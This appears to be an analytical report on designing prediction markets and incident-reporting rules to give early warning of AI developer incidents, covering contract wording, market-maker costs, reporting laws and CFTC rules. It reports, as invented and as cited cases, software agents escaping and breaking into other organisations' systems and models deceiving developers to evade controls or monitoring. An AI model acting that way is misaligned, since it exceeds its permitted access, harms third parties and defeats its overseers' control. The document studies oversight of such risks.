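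A delay can also be a sign of care. If regulators treated it as a sign of danger, they would give developers a reason to release on time whatever their tests found. Early signs are more useful for choosing which developers to examine closely, as when the researchers' complaints helped the analyst narrow her search to ten companies.

### Deadlines, developers and money

Contracts with several deadlines help a reader tell a distant risk from an immediate one. On Polymarket, however, these ladders of deadlines gave no useful information about when events that traders considered unlikely would happen. Weekly deadlines would therefore add little to a market on rare incidents, and they would spread traders' money over more contracts. A quarterly and an annual contract for each developer would probably be enough.

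Asking the same question about several developers would show which one traders were most worried about, but there is little evidence that this would be the one that later had an incident. Some months before FTX collapsed, Metaculus forecasters rated it slightly safer than Binance and Coinbase.

Someone would also have to pay for liquidity. Suppose a sponsor funds an automated market maker of the kind used at Ford and Koch, starts the price at 3 cents and sets *b*, which controls liquidity, at $10,000. If an incident happens and traders push the price to a dollar, the sponsor loses b × ln(1/0.03), or about $35,000. If no incident happens and they push it to zero, the sponsor loses about $300. When the true chance of an incident is 3%, the average loss is at most about $1,350 per contract. Quarterly contracts on five developers would cost up to $27,000 a year on average, with most of the loss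 coming in the rare quarters when an incident happens.

This costs little, but the evidence that spending money produces earlier warnings is mixed. Manifold prices recovered better from manipulation in markets with more traders, but heavier trading made no clear difference to the warnings that Polymarket prices gave before 208 geopolitical events.

### Internal or public trading

Public exchanges bar the employees who know most, so an internal market is the only place they could trade without breaking the rules. An internal market can also settle its contracts from the company's own records, so a contract on an incident pays out even if the public never hears of it.

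The main weakness of such markets is that managers can close one that forecasts trouble, as some have done. A developer could make closing a market harder by sending its prices directly to an outside inspector, which the markets at Google, Ford and Koch did not do. Staff might trade less freely if they knew an inspector was watching, and the inspector would have to keep the prices secret from investors.

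### One contract from wording to resolution

A public contract on the invented case of the escaped agent could read as follows.

> This contract pays $1 if a software agent started by Company X's staff or contractors enters another organisation's computer system without that organisation's permission between 1 January and 31 March, and if Company X, the other organisation or a government body publicly confirms this by 31 December. Otherwise it pays nothing.

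The wording leaves out the agent's motives and the amount of damage, the two points that made Manifold's contracts on AI incidents hard to satisfy or judge. Anthropic's three breaches and the attack on Hugging Face would all have qualified if they had fallen within the dates. The reference to staff and contractors excludes break-ins by customers who misuse the company's product, which are a different risk.

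The contract sets separate deadlines for the incident and its publication. With a single deadline of 31 March, a manager holding No shares could profit by delaying an announcement for a few days, whereas with separate deadlines she would have to delay it for nine months. The drawback is that traders wait longer for their money unless someone confirms an incident sooner.

Suppose the contract opens at 3 cents with the market maker described above. The agent's traces are partly public, as those of OpenAI's agents were.

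| Date | Event | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | An engineer finds the faulty seal; the rules bar her from trading | 3 cents |
| 10 March | The agent damages another company's servers | 3 cents |
| 14 March | Independent researchers notice traces of the agent in public files and buy Yes | 14 cents |
| 17 March | Company X's security team finds the traces in its logs | 14 cents |
| 24 March | A newspaper prints the story | 85 cents |
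| 26 March | Company X confirms it | 98 cents |
| 2 April | The judges resolve the contract Yes after a week for objections | pays $1 |

The price rises four days after the harm and ten days before the newspaper story. A regulator with an alarm set at 10 cents could phone Company X on 14 March, and the security team could start searching its logs three days earlier than it otherwise would. The researchers spend about $1,200 and make a profit of about $15,400, which comes from the sponsor. But somebody who wanted to cause a false alarm could raise the price just as much with the same $1,200. If the researchers overlook the traces, the price stays at 3 cents until the newspaper story and gives no warning.

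The judges should have no stake in the company or the contract, and should publish their reasons. Aviation offers a model. According to Wei and Heim, the Federal Aviation Administration handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA can promise anonymity, and people trust it with their mistakes partly because it cannot punish them. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, has no regulatory powers either. These examples are evidence that neutral bodies get better information, but they don't show that such bodies judge bets well. Clear contract wording matters at least as much as neutral judges, since Polymarket's ordinary process gave the expected answer for almost all the contracts that Fan and colleagues checked.

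### Incidents that nobody publishes

If Company X finds the traces on 17 March but does not disclose them, and the damaged company never identifies its attacker, the contract resolves No on 31 December even though the agent did break in. A low price could therefore mean that Company X is safe, or only that traders expect it not to disclose an incident.

Laws that oblige developers to report incidents might seem to solve this problem. The main ones work as follows.

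| Law | Status | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026; reports are due within 15 days of discovery | State government |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; reports are due within 72 hours | State government |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Has applied to developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025 | European AI Office |
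| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Covers high-risk systems, whose main duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | National regulators |

The New York date comes from a summary on the legal site Mondaq (April 2026), and the postponed EU dates come from the National Law Review (July 2026).

None of these laws makes the reports public. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. Arnold and Llerena explain that officials in the EU may share information with other countries only under confidentiality agreements. A judge who relies on public confirmation therefore could not use a report even if one existed.

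Many incidents would not produce a report. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of "critical safety incident" that has four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the attack on Hugging Face met all the conditions of the fourth category. OpenAI's agents may just have used every available means to solve their task, and an attack that caused limited financial harm is far from a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the laws also cover thefts of models and losses of control that hurt nobody.

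They also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that nobody punishes a developer for reviewing its old test runs and finding its own mistakes. But such reports would be useless for settling a contract on a named developer. Publishing the name would make settlement possible, but a developer whose report could trigger payouts and headlines has good reason to read its legal duty narrowly. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems in other industries rarely pursue both learning and punishment, because the two goals call for opposite designs.

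Random audits could stop payouts from depending on publicity. A developer would agree to let an outside auditor search its records for one quarter in ten, chosen at random after the quarter ends. The contract for that quarter would pay according to what the auditor found, and traders in the other nine quarters would get their money back. Traders could then ignore how secretive the developer is and bet only on what a search would find. But they would have to tie up their money knowing that nine bets in ten would be refunded, so the sponsor would probably need to offer more liquidity to attract them. The auditor could also miss a breach that left few traces.

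### What American exchanges may list

An American exchange can list a new contract without prior review by certifying that it complies with the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*. The CFTC can then prohibit the contract as contrary to the public interest if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or anything unlawful under federal or state law. It can also add similar activities to this list.

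On 4 December 2026, the commission approved a final rule on how it will use this power, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication. The June proposal, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), explains the commission's reasoning. It describes contracts on terrorism, assassination, war and specific acts that break federal law as "highly likely" to be against the public interest, and contracts on acts that break only state law as "likely" to be. It makes an exception for contracts on general crime rates over long periods.

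Applied to AI developers, the proposal's tests would probably give these results. The classifications are inferences from its text, not rulings by the commission.

| Contract | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Terrorists use an AI model in an attack | Prohibited |
| Hackers steal a developer's weights | Prohibited, because the theft is a federal crime |
| A developer's agent enters another company's system | Unclear, because nobody may have intended the entry |
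| An AI system injures people by accident | Outside the rule, unless the accident involves a breach of law |
| A developer pauses research or delays a release | Outside the rule |
| A regulator opens an inquiry into a developer | Outside the rule |

The example contract falls in the unclear row. An exchange could argue that the contract depends on an announcement, which is lawful. The CFTC counts a contract as involving an activity if something that happens in the activity determines the payout. For instance, attendance at a football match is not part of the game, so a contract on attendance does not involve gaming. The argument is weaker for a break-in, because a break-in must have happened for anyone to truthfully confirm it.

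One of the commission's reasons is that people with information about a specific crime should give it to the authorities in confidence, since a public price could alert the criminals. Another is that attackers could buy No to make a target look safe. A contract also fares worse if the only people who know about the event are a single person or people who may not trade, because the price then cannot reflect informed opinion. This applies to a hazard known only to one engineer.

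Considerations in a contract's favour also include its usefulness to businesses that want to insure themselves or plan ahead, the exchange's safeguards against insiders, and the likelihood that a ban would drive trading abroad. The CFTC says contracts on the timing of regulatory actions can help businesses manage risks, which supports contracts on inquiries.

Under the proposal, a review must begin within ten days of listing and can last 90 days. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026), a brief trade report, indicates that the final rule keeps both limits. The commission can ask the exchange to suspend trading during the review but cannot force it to. A contract on incidents in a single quarter could therefore succeed or fail as a warning before the commission decides.

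These limits may change. According to Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting*, Senator Adam Schiff plans to ask Congress to strike the rule down. Even contracts outside the five categories must not be easy to manipulate, which could be a problem if one manager can decide when an incident becomes public.

### Markets, mandatory reports and paid forecasters

A regulator can learn about incidents without a market by requiring developers to report them, or by paying a small group of forecasters to estimate the risk at each developer. The costs in the table are illustrative. The forecasters' fee assumes five people each working two hours a week at $100 an hour.

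| | Speed | Cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public market | Could move before the developer knows, but often moves only hours before the news | Up to $27,000 a year on average for five developers, plus judges | Many: nearly three in four warnings on Polymarket's conflicts when the alarm caught half the cases, and probably more for rarer incidents |
| Mandatory report | After discovery, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California | Staff time at the developer and the agency | Few, since a report describes something that the developer has found |
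| Paid forecasters | As often as the regulator asks for an update | $52,000 a year | Depend on the threshold; rare incidents take years to provide a test |

Mandatory reporting would not have made disclosure faster in July 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic both told the public well within California's 15-day deadline. A duty to report helps when a developer would otherwise stay silent. A report can also include what went wrong, although Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

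Reports from people outside the developer could come sooner. Wei and Heim describe how pesticide regulators in the United States draw on farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories, because no single group sees all the harm. Hugging Face knew about its breach before OpenAI did. SB 53 provides for a channel for the public to report incidents, so the researchers who found the agent's traces on 14 March could have told the state that day.

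Paid forecasters have the advantage that a developer can show them its test logs under a confidentiality agreement. They can also explain why their estimate has risen, and nobody can move that estimate by spending $1,200. But a forecast goes out of date if nobody updates it, as the one on FTX did. Forecasts of rare incidents are also hard to check. If each developer has a 2% chance of an incident in a quarter, five developers will have one incident every two and a half years on average, so a regulator would wait a long time to find out whether its forecasters were accurate.

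A market adds a reward for outsiders who look for trouble. The researchers in the example would earn $15,400 by trading and nothing by reporting to the state. A regulator could instead offer a bounty of the same size for evidence of an undisclosed incident. Like the market's subsidy, the bounty would cost most when there was an incident to find, but the regulator would receive the traces instead of a price of 14 cents.
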